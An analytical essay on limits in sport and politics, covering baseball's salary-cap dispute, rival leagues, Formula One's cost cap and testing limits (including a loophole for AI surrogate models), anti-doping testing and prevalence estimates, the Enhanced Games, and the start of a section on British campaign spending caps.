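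Bruce Meyer, the union's interim director, says the owners are "not seeking to cap their profits or asset values, only player salaries". He puts the players' loss at $500 million (Rapp, 2026, *MLBPA Exec Rips Owners' Salary Cap Proposal*). The union also says players already receive more than 55 percent of revenue as the owners define it, which would make an even split a cut in their share. The owners dispute that figure (Hale, 2026, *MLB Salary Cap and Floor*). They reply that a cap would give small-market clubs a better chance and that players would share in the sport's growth.

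Blum's payroll figures show eight clubs over the cap proposed in the May offer, by a total of $578 million, and twelve under the proposed minimum, by a total of $617 million. If those clubs had moved just far enough to comply and no others had changed, total pay would have risen slightly, with money shifting from players at clubs such as the Dodgers and the New York Mets to players at clubs such as Miami and Cleveland. Players as a group would lose only through slower pay growth later or through the revenue split, which the owners want to enforce by withholding part of each salary until they know the year's revenue.

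The league's figures also give little support to the idea that wages are out of control. Since 2003, when the present tax began, revenue has risen by 247 percent and payrolls by 149 percent, so payrolls have fallen by 28 percent relative to revenue without a cap. Fortune (2026) reports that President Donald Trump, who supports the owners, said of people in sports that "they can't help themselves", which may describe a few rich clubs but not the league as a whole.

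The evidence on whether higher payrolls win titles in baseball is mixed. The Dodgers won the World Series in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 Milwaukee beat Tampa Bay in the first World Series since 1991 between two clubs from the bottom half of the payroll table. Both had opened the season with payrolls well below the minimum that the owners proposed in May. One season is weak evidence, but a study by Stephen Hall, Stefan Szymanski and Andrew Zimbalist (2002) also found a looser link between money and winning in baseball than in English football. In football, higher payrolls came before better results. The study could not show this in baseball for 1980 to 2000 as a whole, although payrolls and results moved more closely together in the 1990s.

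The two sides have come close to agreeing on a different remedy. On 23 November the union agreed that all 30 clubs should share local media revenue equally (Gonzalez, 2026, *MLB offers higher minimum salaries while union eyes local media revenue sharing*). A club that keeps only a thirtieth of each extra dollar from local broadcasts has less reason to outbid other clubs for a star. Equal sharing reduces the prize for winning but leaves clubs free to spend as they like. It could still lower players' pay, because a smaller prize makes every player worth less to the club that signs him.

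### Rival leagues

Players have usually escaped limits on pay when someone outside the league was willing to employ them. Baseball's National League became the only major league in 1892 and soon set a salary ceiling of $2,400. Clubs cheated on it, and the Philadelphia Phillies paid Nap Lajoie $2,600 and Ed Delahanty $3,000. In 1901 Ban Johnson declared his American League a second major league. It had no salary ceiling, and more than 100 National League players joined it. Lajoie moved to the Philadelphia Athletics for $4,000 to $6,000 a year, depending on the account. The Phillies won a court order that barred him from playing for any other club in Pennsylvania, so he moved to Cleveland.

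The two leagues made peace in 1903. They did not bring back the $2,400 ceiling, but each agreed to respect the other's reserve clause, which held down pay more effectively. Under a ceiling, clubs still want each other's players, so they have a reason to make secret payments. The agreement removed that reason by stopping clubs from approaching each other's players. Pay jumped again only when a third league, the Federal League, started hiring. Ty Cobb's salary rose from about $12,000 in 1913 to $20,000 in 1915. The Federal League closed at the end of 1915, after most of its owners accepted a settlement.

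Colombia's professional league broke wage limits in several countries at once. After a dispute with the national football federation, the league was operating outside FIFA, the world governing body, in 1949, so its clubs could sign foreign players without paying their old clubs. Argentina's players had just been on strike over pay and conditions, and the Bogotá club Millonarios signed several of the best, including Alfredo Di Stéfano. English clubs could pay no more than £12 a week. In 1950 Charlie Mitten left Manchester United for another Bogotá club, Santa Fe, for a reported signing fee of £5,000 and a salary of £5,000 a year, about eight times the English maximum.

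FIFA ended the exodus by bargaining with the Colombians. Under a 1951 pact, Colombia rejoined FIFA and its clubs could keep their foreign players until 1954, when the players had to go back. Mitten had already returned home, where he received a six-month ban and a £250 fine. The settlement restored the English wage limit almost completely, because footballers had no other rich league outside FIFA to join. The maximum rose only to £14 in 1951 and lasted another ten years, until the players threatened to strike.

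The World Hockey Association, which began play in 1972, challenged the NHL's version of the reserve clause. Its Winnipeg club signed Bobby Hull, one of the NHL's biggest stars, for about $2.7 million over ten years, with $1 million up front. A federal judge in Philadelphia then barred the NHL from using the clause to stop players from moving. Average NHL pay roughly tripled in five years as clubs bid to keep their players.

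Neither league could afford this for long. In 1979 four WHA clubs joined the NHL, paying $6 million each, and the rest closed. NHL clubs reclaimed most of the players whose rights they had held. Pay did not fall, but with only one league hiring, it grew much more slowly in the 1980s. The merger restored much of the owners' bargaining power without a formal cap, which the NHL did not introduce until 2005.

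LIV Golf has lasted longer against the PGA Tour because its backer could bear losses that would have closed an ordinary league. The Tour had no wage cap, but it paid golfers mainly according to their results and restricted their appearances in rival events. LIV started in June 2022 with money from Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. It offered $25 million in prizes at each tournament and signing fees that were reportedly $200 million for Phil Mickelson and at least $300 million for Jon Rahm. The Tour suspended the players who left and raised its own prizes, including the Players Championship purse, which rose from $15 million in 2021 to $25 million in 2023.

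In June 2023 the Tour and the Saudi fund announced a plan to combine their businesses but did not complete it. In January 2024 the Tour instead took $1.5 billion from a group of American sports investors and began giving its players shares in a new company. Two years later it offered a few of LIV's leading players a way to return. Brooks Koepka returned on condition that he give $5 million to charity and receive no shares for five years. No merger restored the old terms, and the Tour kept its higher prizes even as players began to come back.

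## Formula One's cost cap and its sliding limits on testing

Formula One is the leading international series for single-seat racing cars. Its teams design their own cars, so they compete in engineering as much as in driving. Until 2021 a team could spend as much as it liked, and richer teams bought the best people, technology and facilities, which directly affected their results (Barretto 2026, *What is the F1 cost cap and why has it gone up?*). The FIA, which governs the sport, now caps what each team may spend on its car in a year. It also limits how much each team may test its car's aerodynamics (how air flows around it), and the most successful teams get the least testing.

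The teams approved the cost cap unanimously, according to the FIA (2025). The richest teams stood to lose an advantage but also to save the most money.

### What the cap covers

The cap was $145 million in 2021, $140 million in 2022 and $135 million from 2023 to 2025, plus inflation. The FIA raised it to $215 million for 2026. Barretto calls this roughly neutral because several costs moved inside the cap at the same time. Teams used to have a separate allowance for capital spending of $36 million over four years, but the yearly depreciation of what they buy now counts towards the main cap. They also used to count only the share of an employee's time spent on Formula One. Now, with a few exceptions, they must count the full cost of anyone who works on it at all.

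The cap rose by less than the dollar figures suggest, because inflation and other adjustments had already lifted the old cap well above $135 million. In November 2026 the FIA found that the Williams team had exceeded the 2025 cap by £627,000, or 0.48 percent, according to Formula 1's *FIA confirm Williams’ minor 2025 Cost Cap overspend breach*. Those figures imply a 2025 cap of about £131 million. The 2026 cap is £170 million at the FIA's exchange rate, about 30 percent more.

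Under the FIA's *Section D* (2026), the financial rules for teams, the cap excludes the pay of drivers and of the three highest-paid other employees, as well as marketing, property, and legal, finance and personnel work. Barretto also lists travel to races and, since this year, catering and health and safety. Most of these have little effect on a car's speed, but drivers and senior engineers affect it a great deal. The team principal and the chief technical officer usually take two of the three exempt places. Teams can therefore still bid without limit for a star driver or a leading designer.

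Several teams belong to carmakers, which could do work for them that doesn't appear in the team's accounts. The FIA therefore requires each team to count Formula One work done by other companies in its group. The team principal, chief executive, finance chief, technical director and a representative of the team's owner must each sign a declaration that the accounts are complete. The team must keep its records, including emails, for five years.

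### Red Bull's overspend and the later reviews

In the cap's first year, Red Bull reported costs of £114.3 million against a limit of £118.0 million. The FIA found that the team had wrongly excluded or adjusted £5.6 million in 13 categories, including catering, bonuses and travel. The correction put Red Bull £1.86 million over the cap, or 1.6 percent. If the team had treated a tax credit correctly, it would have been £433,000 over, or 0.37 percent, according to the FIA statement reproduced in Autosport's *Full FIA report on Red Bull F1 cost cap breach and penalty*. The FIA found no evidence of bad faith.

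Red Bull settled in October 2022, accepting a $7 million fine, about three times the overspend, and a 10 percent cut to its aerodynamic testing allowance for a year. The testing cut was probably the stronger deterrent. Fines do not count towards the cap under the 2026 rules, so a rich team can pay one without spending any less on its car, but it cannot use money to recover lost testing. Neither penalty changed the 2021 results, so Red Bull's driver Max Verstappen kept the championship he had won more than ten months before the settlement.

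The FIA found no overspending in 2024, only a minor reporting breach by Aston Martin. Red Bull was still the only team to have exceeded the cap when that review came out, according to *FIA announce outcome of cost cap review following breach rumours*. The latest review, published on 25 November 2026 after eight months' work, found that Williams had also exceeded the cap and that Alpine had committed a reporting breach. Williams had left out administrative costs of restructuring the company because it believed they fell outside the cap. It will lose 1.5 percent of its testing for a year and pay a fine. F1VILÁG's *A Williams és az Alpine is megsértette az F1 pénzügyi szabályait* (2026) reports that the amount of the fine is undisclosed. A 1.5 percent cut takes four wind-tunnel runs from a team entitled to 288 in a period.

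Teams have thus kept close to the cap. No team has come near overspending by more than 5 percent, which would bring a compulsory deduction of championship points. How far total spending has fallen is less clear, because the pay of drivers and each team's best designers is not capped or audited in the same way.

### Less testing for the winners

Teams test aerodynamics in wind tunnels and on computers. In a tunnel, they blow air over a model of the car no larger than 60 percent of full size. On a computer, they divide the space around a digital car into small cells and solve the equations of airflow across them, a method called computational fluid dynamics, or CFD.

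The FIA's *Section F* (2026), the sport's operational rules, splits the year into six testing periods of about eight to ten weeks. The baseline for each period is 320 wind-tunnel runs, 80 hours with the wind on, 2,000 new shapes in simulation and 6 million "allocation unit hours" of computing. The FIA multiplies these figures by a percentage that depends on the team's place in the constructors' championship, the contest between teams. The percentage is 70 for the champion and rises by five points for each place below that.

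| Championship place | Share of baseline | Wind-tunnel runs | New simulated shapes | Computing (million units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 70% | 224 | 1,400 | 4.2 |
| 2nd | 75% | 240 | 1,500 | 4.5 |
| 7th | 100% | 320 | 2,000 | 6.0 |
| 10th or lower, or a new team | 115% | 368 | 2,300 | 6.9 |

The previous year's final standings determine each team's testing limits for the first three periods, and the standings at the end of the third period determine them for the rest. Haas dropped from sixth in mid-2025 to eighth at the end of the season, so it began 2026 with 32 more wind-tunnel runs and 200 more simulated shapes per period, according to The Race's *The aero restrictions each F1 team will face in 2026*. Dropping one place adds only 16 runs and 100 shapes, so a team has little reason to lose on purpose.

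To meter computing, the FIA uses a formula:

AUh = cores × seconds × GHz / 3600

Here "cores" is the number of processor cores that a simulation uses, "seconds" is how long it runs and "GHz" is the processors' peak clock speed. An hour on 1,000 cores at 3 GHz uses 1,000 × 3,600 × 3 / 3,600, or 3,000 units. The champion's allowance of 4.2 million units covers 1,400 such hours. An eight-week period has 1,344 hours, so the champion could run such a machine day and night throughout.

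Together, the limits on computing and on shapes also mean that a team must test fewer designs if it wants more detailed simulations. At every place in the table, the computing allowance is 3,000 units per new shape, so a team that uses all its shapes has an average of one hour on 1,000 cores for each.

The formula counts cores and clock speed but not how much a processor does in each cycle, so teams gain by choosing efficient chips and writing efficient software. The FIA limits the advantage from chips by requiring any type of hardware a team declares to be available to all the others. It also bars teams from declaring a clock speed below the manufacturer's standard one, which would understate their computing use.

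Verification starts before a simulation runs, when each team declares the make, location, number of cores and clock speed of the computers it will use for CFD. A team may use only one wind tunnel a year. For each simulation, it must store the complete digital surface of the car for at least 24 months, so that inspectors can check whether a supposedly old shape was really new. The team also takes time-stamped pictures of every wind tunnel run. It reports its testing within 14 days of the end of each period, and the FIA sends independent inspectors from time to time. Work by suppliers and sister companies counts towards the same limits.

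A team that exceeds a limit loses at least ten times the excess from its later allowance. If it makes 325 wind-tunnel runs instead of 320, it gets at most 270 in the next period. Assuming a run is about equally valuable in both periods, a team gains from cheating only if the chance of detection is below one in ten. With stored shapes and declared machines, the chance is probably much higher.

### AI predictions that the meter does not count

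These checks leave one gap in the limits on computing, which is the use of surrogate models. Engineers can train these AI systems on past simulations to predict how air will flow around a new shape. A prediction takes seconds because the model does not solve the equations of airflow.

The FIA divides a simulation into preparation, solving and post-processing (working on the results). Its limits on computing and on the number of shapes apply only to solving. Since the rules class any AI "based on simulation results" as post-processing, a team can apparently query a trained model about any number of new shapes without using either allowance. An older shortcut, adjoint computation, calculates which small changes to a shape would help most, but the FIA counts it as part of solving.

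The FIA might still object to some uses. Its definition of restricted testing includes any numerical simulation of a car from which a team infers aerodynamic forces, and a surrogate model's prediction arguably qualifies. But even if it does, neither limit provides a way to count it.

In a test by IBM and the racing-car maker Dallara, CFD took several hours to find the best of several versions of a diffuser, the part under the rear of a car that helps to hold it to the road. A surrogate model picked the same one in about 10 seconds, according to IBM Research's *Where the frontiers of high-speed racing and computing meet*. At that speed, a model could rank 1,400 shapes, the champion's whole allowance for a period, in under four hours. The test used a car resembling a Le Mans prototype, though, and carefully prepared training data. *Faster by Design* (2026), the paper behind the result, describes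 a simplified car that Dallara's experts designed for the purpose and simulations that they adjusted and checked.

Formula One teams already use such models. Racing Bulls evaluates thousands of design variants with software from the Swiss company Neural Concept, according to The Engineer's *VCARB F1 team accelerates car design with AI*. Neural Concept lists the FIA's caps among the constraints that had limited engineers to a handful of designs at a time, and offers models trained on old CFD data as the way past that limit. The company is promoting its own product, but it describes displacement quite openly. PYMNTS's *The Fastest Brains in Formula One Are Now Artificial* (2026) counted eight new AI deals across the sport in six months, though some may not involve aerodynamics.

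Surrogate models are still an imperfect substitute for CFD. *Benchmarking Convolutional Neural Network and Graph Neural Network based Surrogate Models* (2025), which tested two kinds on real car shapes, treats them as a way to search widely before checking the most promising designs with ordinary CFD. In Formula One, both that check and producing fresh training data use up a team's allowance, and a team may not use another team's test data. The allowance therefore still limits how many designs a team can confirm and how quickly it can improve its model, but not how many designs it can consider.

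The cost cap also limits what teams can spend to make up for restricted testing. A team that licenses AI software to make its car faster, or hires people to run it, must pay for this out of the same $215 million. In the first section's two-rival contest, an uncapped substitute returned total spending to its original level. The cost cap should prevent that here, so the substitute mainly changes what teams buy. The advantage of a large archive of old simulations is harder to offset, because a team that built one before 2021 had no spending limit. New car rules like those of 2026 probably make such archives less useful.

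So far the FIA has mostly not regulated teams' use of AI. In 2024 the newspaper Corriere dello Sport asked Stefano Domenicali, Formula One's chief executive, whether the sport needed to restrict it. Domenicali said that Formula One and the FIA used AI too, and that the sport was not ready to regulate it, according to Nextgen-Auto's *F1 not ready to regulate use of AI*. The FIA has since expanded its own use of AI. *AI to help design future F1 cars after AWS becomes FIA partner* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud-computing business will help the FIA shape the 2030 car rules by answering aerodynamic questions in hours instead of months.

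Two other changes could affect the gap. From 2028 the FIA will let teams run the solver on graphics processors, the chips on which most AI models run. The present formula is built around ordinary processor cores, so the FIA will have to revise how it counts computing, and that would be a natural time to decide whether to count AI as well. The FIA is also banning some of this year's aerodynamic devices for 2027. Nikolas Tombazis, who oversees single-seater racing at the FIA, admits in The Race's *What's behind F1's set of 2027 aero bans* that the FIA was surprised by some of the areas in which teams competed. Tighter rules on a car's shape leave teams fewer improvements to find, so extra testing is less valuable, whether they do it in a tunnel, with CFD or with AI.

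### Closer racing, or a protected lead?

The constructors' championship has changed hands more often since the limits began. Mercedes won eight titles in a row from 2014 to 2021. Red Bull won the next two, McLaren won in 2024 and 2025, and Mercedes has led in 2026. Two of these changes came with new technical rules, in 2022 and 2026, which tend to change the order of the teams anyway. McLaren's rise is better evidence of the limits' effect because it happened while the rules were fairly stable.

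McLaren finished fifth in 2022 and so began 2023 with 90 percent of the baseline. Red Bull, as champion, was entitled to 70 percent, which its penalty cut to 63. McLaren could therefore do 43 percent more testing than Red Bull. Red Bull still won 21 of the 22 races in 2023, but much of that car's design probably dated from before the penalty, and a year later McLaren had overtaken Red Bull. We would expect such a delay if testing allowances affect the next car more than the current one. But McLaren also opened its own wind tunnel in 2023 and reorganised its engineering staff, so the extra testing cannot explain all of its improvement. In 2025 McLaren won the championship again with the smallest allowance of any team.

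Mercedes finished second in 2025, so it started this year with 75 percent of the baseline testing allowance, only slightly more than McLaren's 70. Its engine does not fully explain its lead, since McLaren also uses Mercedes engines. A team with a better idea can evidently stay ahead of rivals who test much more.

The main objection to the cap is that it can lock in an early lead. Before 2021, a rich team that had misjudged a new set of rules could spend its way back. Under the cap it has the same budget as the leader, so it can catch up only by using the money better or by testing more. The FIA tried to prevent head starts by banning wind-tunnel and CFD work on the 2026 cars before 1 January 2025 (Cooper, 2023, *FIA formalises ban on 2026 F1 aero testing*). But it could not stop engineers from thinking about the new rules or sketching designs (Motor Sport, *F1's 2026 development ban*).

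The objection is strongest for engines. Their makers have a separate cost cap, $190 million in 2026, and the FIA also locks in an engine's design after approving it. A maker with a weak engine could therefore be unable to improve it even with money to spare. To address this, the FIA has a scheme called Additional Development and Upgrade Opportunities, which lets makers that fall behind spend more and make additional changes to their engines. They also get more time on test benches, where the FIA requires a photograph every ten minutes to show what is being tested.

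The FIA measures each engine's performance during races, over three periods a year. A maker whose engine is between 2 and 4 percent behind the best gets 70 extra test hours for that period. The allowance rises in steps to 230 hours for a maker more than 10 percent behind. Autosport reported around the time of the Canadian Grand Prix that Honda, which supplies Aston Martin, was planning upgrades under the scheme.

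A maker can receive at most 690 hours in a year. That is far less than the 5,430 hours the FIA allowed each maker for developing its 2026 engine between 2023 and 2025, though late hours may be more useful once a maker knows what is wrong. The steps also give a maker close to the line a small incentive to run its engine slightly below its best while the FIA is measuring, if it can accept losing points. A maker 2.1 percent behind gets 70 hours, while one 1.9 percent behind gets none.

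## Anti-doping rules in sport

A ban on doping is a cap set at zero. Formula One's inspectors can check stored files and declared machines, but drug use leaves only traces in an athlete's blood and urine, and some of these vanish within days. The ban therefore depends heavily on how likely testers are to catch violators.

### Two athletes and a drug

Suppose two equally good athletes compete each season for a prize worth 100. Doping raises an athlete's chance of beating a clean rival from 50 to 80 percent, but its expense and health risks are together equivalent to losing 10. If both stay clean, each expects 50. If only one dopes, the doper expects 80 − 10 = 70 and the other expects 20. If both dope, their chances are equal again and each expects 50 − 10 = 40. Each athlete therefore gains 20 by doping, whatever the other does, but when both dope, each expects 10 less than if both had stayed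 clean.

With testing, a doper who is caught loses the season's prize and serves a four-year ban, the standard penalty for deliberate use of the more serious drugs. The four missed seasons would have been worth 200 in a clean sport but only 160 in one where everybody dopes, because a season there is worth 40. If the chance of detection is d, doping is worth 70 − 280d against a clean rival and 40 − 210d against a doper.

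| Chance of detection in a season | Doping against a clean rival (staying clean earns 50) | Doping against a doper (staying clean earns 20) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.0 | 40.0 | Dope |
| 1% | 67.2 | 37.9 | Dope |
| 5% | 56.0 | 29.5 | Dope |
| 8% | 47.6 | 23.2 | Do as the rival does |
| 10% | 42.0 | 19.0 | Stay clean |

At a detection rate of 8 percent, the sport could end up either clean or dirty, depending on whether athletes expect their rivals to dope. Longer bans help less than they seem to. With an eight-year ban, a detection rate of about 4 percent, rather than 7, would in theory be enough to deter an athlete whose rival is clean, but few athletes have eight good seasons left to lose.

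### How the testing works

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), founded in 1999, publishes the World Anti-Doping Code, which sports federations and national agencies apply. A revised Code takes effect on 1 January 2027. More than 60 countries have not finished preparing for it, according to Euronews' *WADA prepares for new Anti-Doping Code to take effect* (2026).

The Code holds athletes strictly liable for any banned substance in their samples, however it got there. Testers could rarely prove intent, so most cases would fail without this rule. Athletes who show that they did not mean to dope can get a shorter ban, but some still lose results because of a contaminated supplement.

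Many drugs work during training, and their benefits can last after the drugs are no longer detectable. Testers therefore visit athletes at home and at training camps. World Aquatics reports 5,345 samples for its sports in 2025, of which 4,073 were taken outside competitions. The programme covered 1,786 athletes, or about three samples each. Leading athletes must report their whereabouts so that testers can make surprise visits, and must include an hour each day when they will be at a named place. Three whereabouts failures within 12 months count as a violation even if the athlete never tests positive. In the last three months of 2025, UK Anti-Doping carried out 2,151 tests and recorded five positive results and ten whereabouts failures.

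### Cycling's 50 percent limit and the passport

In the 1990s many professional cyclists used synthetic EPO, a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells and so carry more oxygen. Laboratories had no usable test for it until 2000, so in 1997 the UCI, cycling's governing body, limited haematocrit, the share of blood volume made up of red cells, to 50 percent for men. A rider above the limit had to stop racing for at least 15 days. The UCI called this a health measure, and a high reading did not count as a doping offence.

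The limit probably ended the most dangerous doping, but it also gave riders a target. They could check their own blood with a small centrifuge, take EPO until they were just under 50, and dilute their blood with saline if an inspector was coming. Tyler Hamilton, a former Tour de France rider, describes this routine in *The Secret Race* (2012), written with Daniel Coyle. The rule favoured riders with naturally low levels, because a rider at 42 could add eight points and a rider at 49 could add only one. Some riders still misjudged their levels, including Marco Pantani, who was leading the 1999 Giro d'Italia with two stages left when he was removed from the race for a reading of 52 percent.

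The biological passport, which the UCI introduced in 2008, replaces the common threshold with a personal one. Software uses an athlete's earlier samples to predict the range for the next values, mainly of haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen) and young red cells. EPO raises the number of young cells, and the body makes fewer of them after the athlete stops taking it, so unusually high and unusually low values are both suspicious. Experts then consider other explanations, such as illness or altitude training. A rider can no longer go from 42 to 50 without attracting attention, even if the drug has left the body.

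Small doses of EPO can still leave an athlete's blood values within the personal range. In an experiment that Michael Ashenden and colleagues published in 2011, ten volunteers injected EPO twice a week for up to 12 weeks. Their total haemoglobin rose by about 10 percent, roughly the same increase as from transfusing two bags of blood, and the passport software flagged none of them while they were taking it.

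Evidence from real competitors suggests that doping has become less extreme since the passport began. Mario Zorzoli and Francesca Rossi, who worked on the UCI's programme, reported in 2010 that abnormal counts of young red cells had become much rarer among cyclists. Riders may have stopped doping or learned to take smaller, steadier doses. Sergei Iljukov and colleagues (2020) found that elite Russian women's distance-running results worsened after the passport was introduced, although other pressures against doping in Russia also grew in those years. Cycling times are harder to interpret. In 2024 Tadej Pogačar climbed to Plateau de Beille more than three minutes faster than Pantani had in 1998, but he had a much better bicycle, better nutrition and different race tactics.

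### How many athletes still dope

Worldwide, 0.78 percent of samples tested positive in 2024, according to WADA figures cited by the French anti-doping agency, AFLD (2026). Anonymous surveys produce much higher estimates of doping. In the best known, *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018), Rolf Ulrich and colleagues questioned 2,167 athletes in 2011 and estimated that 43.6 percent of those at the athletics World Championships and 57.1 percent of those at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year. At the same events, 0.5 and 3.6 percent of biological tests, respectively, were positive, according to the University of Tübingen.

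The survey used a randomised-response design, which estimates how common doping is in a group without revealing whether any individual doped. Each athlete thought of someone whose date of birth they knew. If that person was born on the 1st to the 10th of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question about whether the birthday was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. Only the athlete knew which question they were answering. About a third should get the harmless question and half of these should answer yes, so about 17 percent of all answers would be yes even if nobody had doped. The estimate that 43.6 percent had doped corresponds to about 46 percent of all answers being yes.

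A second method at the same events gave much lower results. Athletes read four statements about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many of the five were true. The birthday statements alone should average two, but the athletes reported averages of about 1.8 and 1.9, which implied a negative rate of doping. Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden figures*, assumed that some athletes had ignored the instructions and picked a safe answer. After correcting for this, they estimated doping at 21.2 percent at the World Championships and 10.6 percent at the Pan-Arab Games. They noted that most other surveys of this kind put doping in elite sport between 0 and 25 percent.

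Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, replied that athletes may have lost count. Under that assumption, the same answers imply that at least 37 and 40 percent had doped. Their best argument is that when a control question asked about dietary supplements, which around 70 percent of elite athletes take, the first survey method gave 70.1 percent and the second gave 8.6 percent.

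Careless answers do not easily explain the high figures either. Random answering pulls the first method's estimates towards 50 percent, so it cannot have pushed the Pan-Arab figure up to 57. If the true rate at the World Championships was 20 percent, nearly four in five athletes would have had to answer at random to produce an estimate of 43.6. Ulrich and colleagues cautiously conclude that the rate was at least 30 percent at the World Championships and 45 percent at the Pan-Arab Games. These figures come from two events 15 years ago and do not show how common doping is now.

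Newer estimates are lower and cover different groups. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies and estimated that 14.1 percent of competitive athletes in samples from several sports had doped in the past year, with a margin from 8.9 to 21.1 percent. The athletes range from schoolboys to international stars, and most of the studies come from Europe. In the studies that checked, an average of 29 percent of respondents had not followed the instructions. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes*, a survey that asked directly, found that 6.5 to 9.2 percent had used something on WADA's list in the past year without a medical exemption. Only 2.9 percent admitted using the most serious kinds of drugs and methods, though direct questions probably miss some dopers.

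These figures allow a rough estimate of the chance of detection. Sagoe and colleagues put the share of tested athletes sanctioned each year at 0.6 to 0.7 percent. If 14.1 percent dope, testers catch about one doper in 20 each year, and if 43.6 percent do, about one in 70. In the two-athlete example, an athlete does better by doping at both rates. Only the American survey's figures give a chance high enough, 7 to 10 percent, that staying clean can be the better choice. The true chance of detection is probably lower in each case, because some of those punished took a banned substance by accident. Many athletes evidently stay clean for reasons other than fear of a ban.

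### When the checker fails

Testing also depends on honest laboratories, and in Russia the state took control of them. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor who investigated for WADA, reported in 2016 that more than 1,000 Russian athletes in over 30 sports had benefited from a scheme to hide positive tests between 2011 and 2015. The Moscow laboratory told the sports ministry about positive samples, and the ministry decided which athletes to protect. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, staff passed samples through a hole in the laboratory wall at night, and security agents opened the supposedly tamper-proof bottles so that the urine could be swapped for clean urine. More frequent tests would not have helped, since the state controlled the results. WADA learned the details mainly from whistleblowers, including the laboratory's former director, Grigory Rodchenkov.

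In November 2026 WADA's board approved limits on a host country's anti-doping agency's role in planning tests and choosing which athletes to test at its own Games, according to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026). These limits apply only at the Games, and national agencies still do much of the testing between them.

A dispute over 23 Chinese swimmers has damaged trust in WADA. The swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a heart drug, at a domestic meeting in January 2021. China's anti-doping agency blamed contamination in a hotel kitchen, did not suspend them and announced nothing. WADA decided that it could not disprove this explanation and did not appeal. Some of the swimmers won medals at the Tokyo Olympics that summer. The case became public only in April 2024, so athletes elsewhere could not judge the explanation before then. Travis Tygart, head of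 the American anti-doping agency, accused WADA of helping to cover up the case. Eric Cottier, a Swiss former prosecutor whom WADA appointed to review it, found no favouritism and called the decision not to appeal reasonable.

The United States has withheld its dues over this case and over WADA's earlier handling of Russia. It now owes $11.4 million, including almost $4 million for 2026, which is about 8 percent of WADA's budget for that year. The loss could double, because the Olympic movement matches what governments pay. Russia has not paid either, but says sanctions have blocked its transfers. WADA has approved a budget of $56.3 million for 2027, up 8.5 percent, after two years in which it cut research funding and left some posts empty. Its risk committee considers finances the agency's biggest risk (Carveth, 2026, *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*). A government can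 withhold money to press for stricter checks, but another government could do the same to protect its own athletes.

### The Enhanced Games

On 24 May 2026 a private company held the first Enhanced Games in Las Vegas, where athletes could openly use performance-enhancing drugs. Like the rival leagues that broke wage limits, it attracted competitors with money. Winners received $250,000, and anyone who beat a world record could earn $1 million (The Washington Times, 2026). Every competitor was due to receive some money, according to a report published before the event, *Enhanced Games Announces Swimming Events and Prize Money Format* (Folsom, 2026).

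The 42 athletes competed in swimming, sprinting and weightlifting. Bangor University (2026) counts one world record in 22 events, by the Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev, who swam the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the official record. He wore a type of suit that ordinary competitions forbid, so drugs may not explain the difference. Three winners, the sprinters Fred Kerley and Tristan Evelyn and the swimmer Hunter Armstrong, said they were clean, Front Office Sports reports. Athletics officials had provisionally suspended Kerley in 2025 over whereabouts failures. He had predicted that Usain Bolt's 100 metres record of 9.58 seconds would fall. He won the race in 9.97 seconds, which would have put him last in the Olympic final in Paris, according to AP's *Kerley runs 9.97 at Enhanced Games*.

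The results show that a drug can fail to make up for a gap in ability, a possibility that the example of two equal athletes leaves out. They do not show that doping has little effect, because the field was small, many of the leading athletes in these sports stayed away, and the clean winners may have been better than their opponents.

In June 2025, World Aquatics had tried to prevent such an exit with a rule that lets it exclude anyone who takes part in or supports an event that allows doping. The company sued World Aquatics, USA Swimming and WADA for up to $800 million that August, arguing that they were illegally blocking a competitor. A federal judge in New York dismissed the case in November 2025. The prize money may still draw people away. Armstrong says eight members of the American national team have asked how to enter the next Games (Stewart, 2026, *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean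 At Enhanced Games*).

### Permitting drugs under medical supervision

The philosopher Julian Savulescu, with Bennett Foddy and Megan Clayton, made the best-known case for allowing some drugs in *Why we should allow performance enhancing drugs in sport* (2004). They proposed that officials test athletes' health and ban only what is unsafe. For example, athletes could use any means to raise their haematocrit, the proportion of red cells in their blood, up to a safe limit, since the rules already let them raise it by sleeping in expensive low-oxygen tents. Some people also have naturally high levels, such as the Finnish skier Eero Mäntyranta, who won Olympic titles in the 1960s and had a genetic mutation that gave him far more red cells than his rivals. Savulescu and his colleagues argued that a ban favours athletes who have lucky genes or cheat undetected, and drives athletes to take drugs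 in secret without proper medical care.

In the two-athlete example, suppose supervision reduces the harm of doping from 10 to 3. If both athletes then dope legally, each expects 47, compared with 40 if both dope in secret and 50 if both stay clean. The proposal is therefore most attractive where testing has failed. It also takes away a choice, because an athlete who refuses drugs has only a 20 percent chance of winning.

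Allowing athletes to take drugs under medical supervision would not remove the need for testing, because they would still gain by exceeding the safe dose. Cycling tried such a limit from 1997, and riders diluted their blood to pass the checks. Officials would also have to set safe levels for each drug and for combinations of drugs, often without good evidence about the doses athletes use. Team doctors are supposed to protect athletes' health, but they also work for people who want those athletes to win.

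## Limits on campaign spending

Money is easier to trace than drugs, because a campaign buys its advertisements and leaflets from sellers who can produce receipts. Britain has capped candidates' spending since 1883. The United States passed similar caps in 1974, but its Supreme Court struck most of them down within two years, reasoning that campaign money pays for speech.

### Britain's limits since 1883

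The British election of 1880 was unusually corrupt and expensive, and the two main parties responded by passing the Corrupt and Illegal Practices Prevention Act three years later. The Act set a maximum for each candidate's spending, which rose with the number of voters and was higher in rural constituencies (counties) than in towns (boroughs). Candidates had to hand in receipts within weeks of the election, and the Home Office checked them. Anyone who broke the rules risked a fine, a ban from future elections or prison. About 99.7 percent of candidates between 1885 and 2010 reported their spending on time, according to Fouirnaies (2016), in *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Electoral Competition?*

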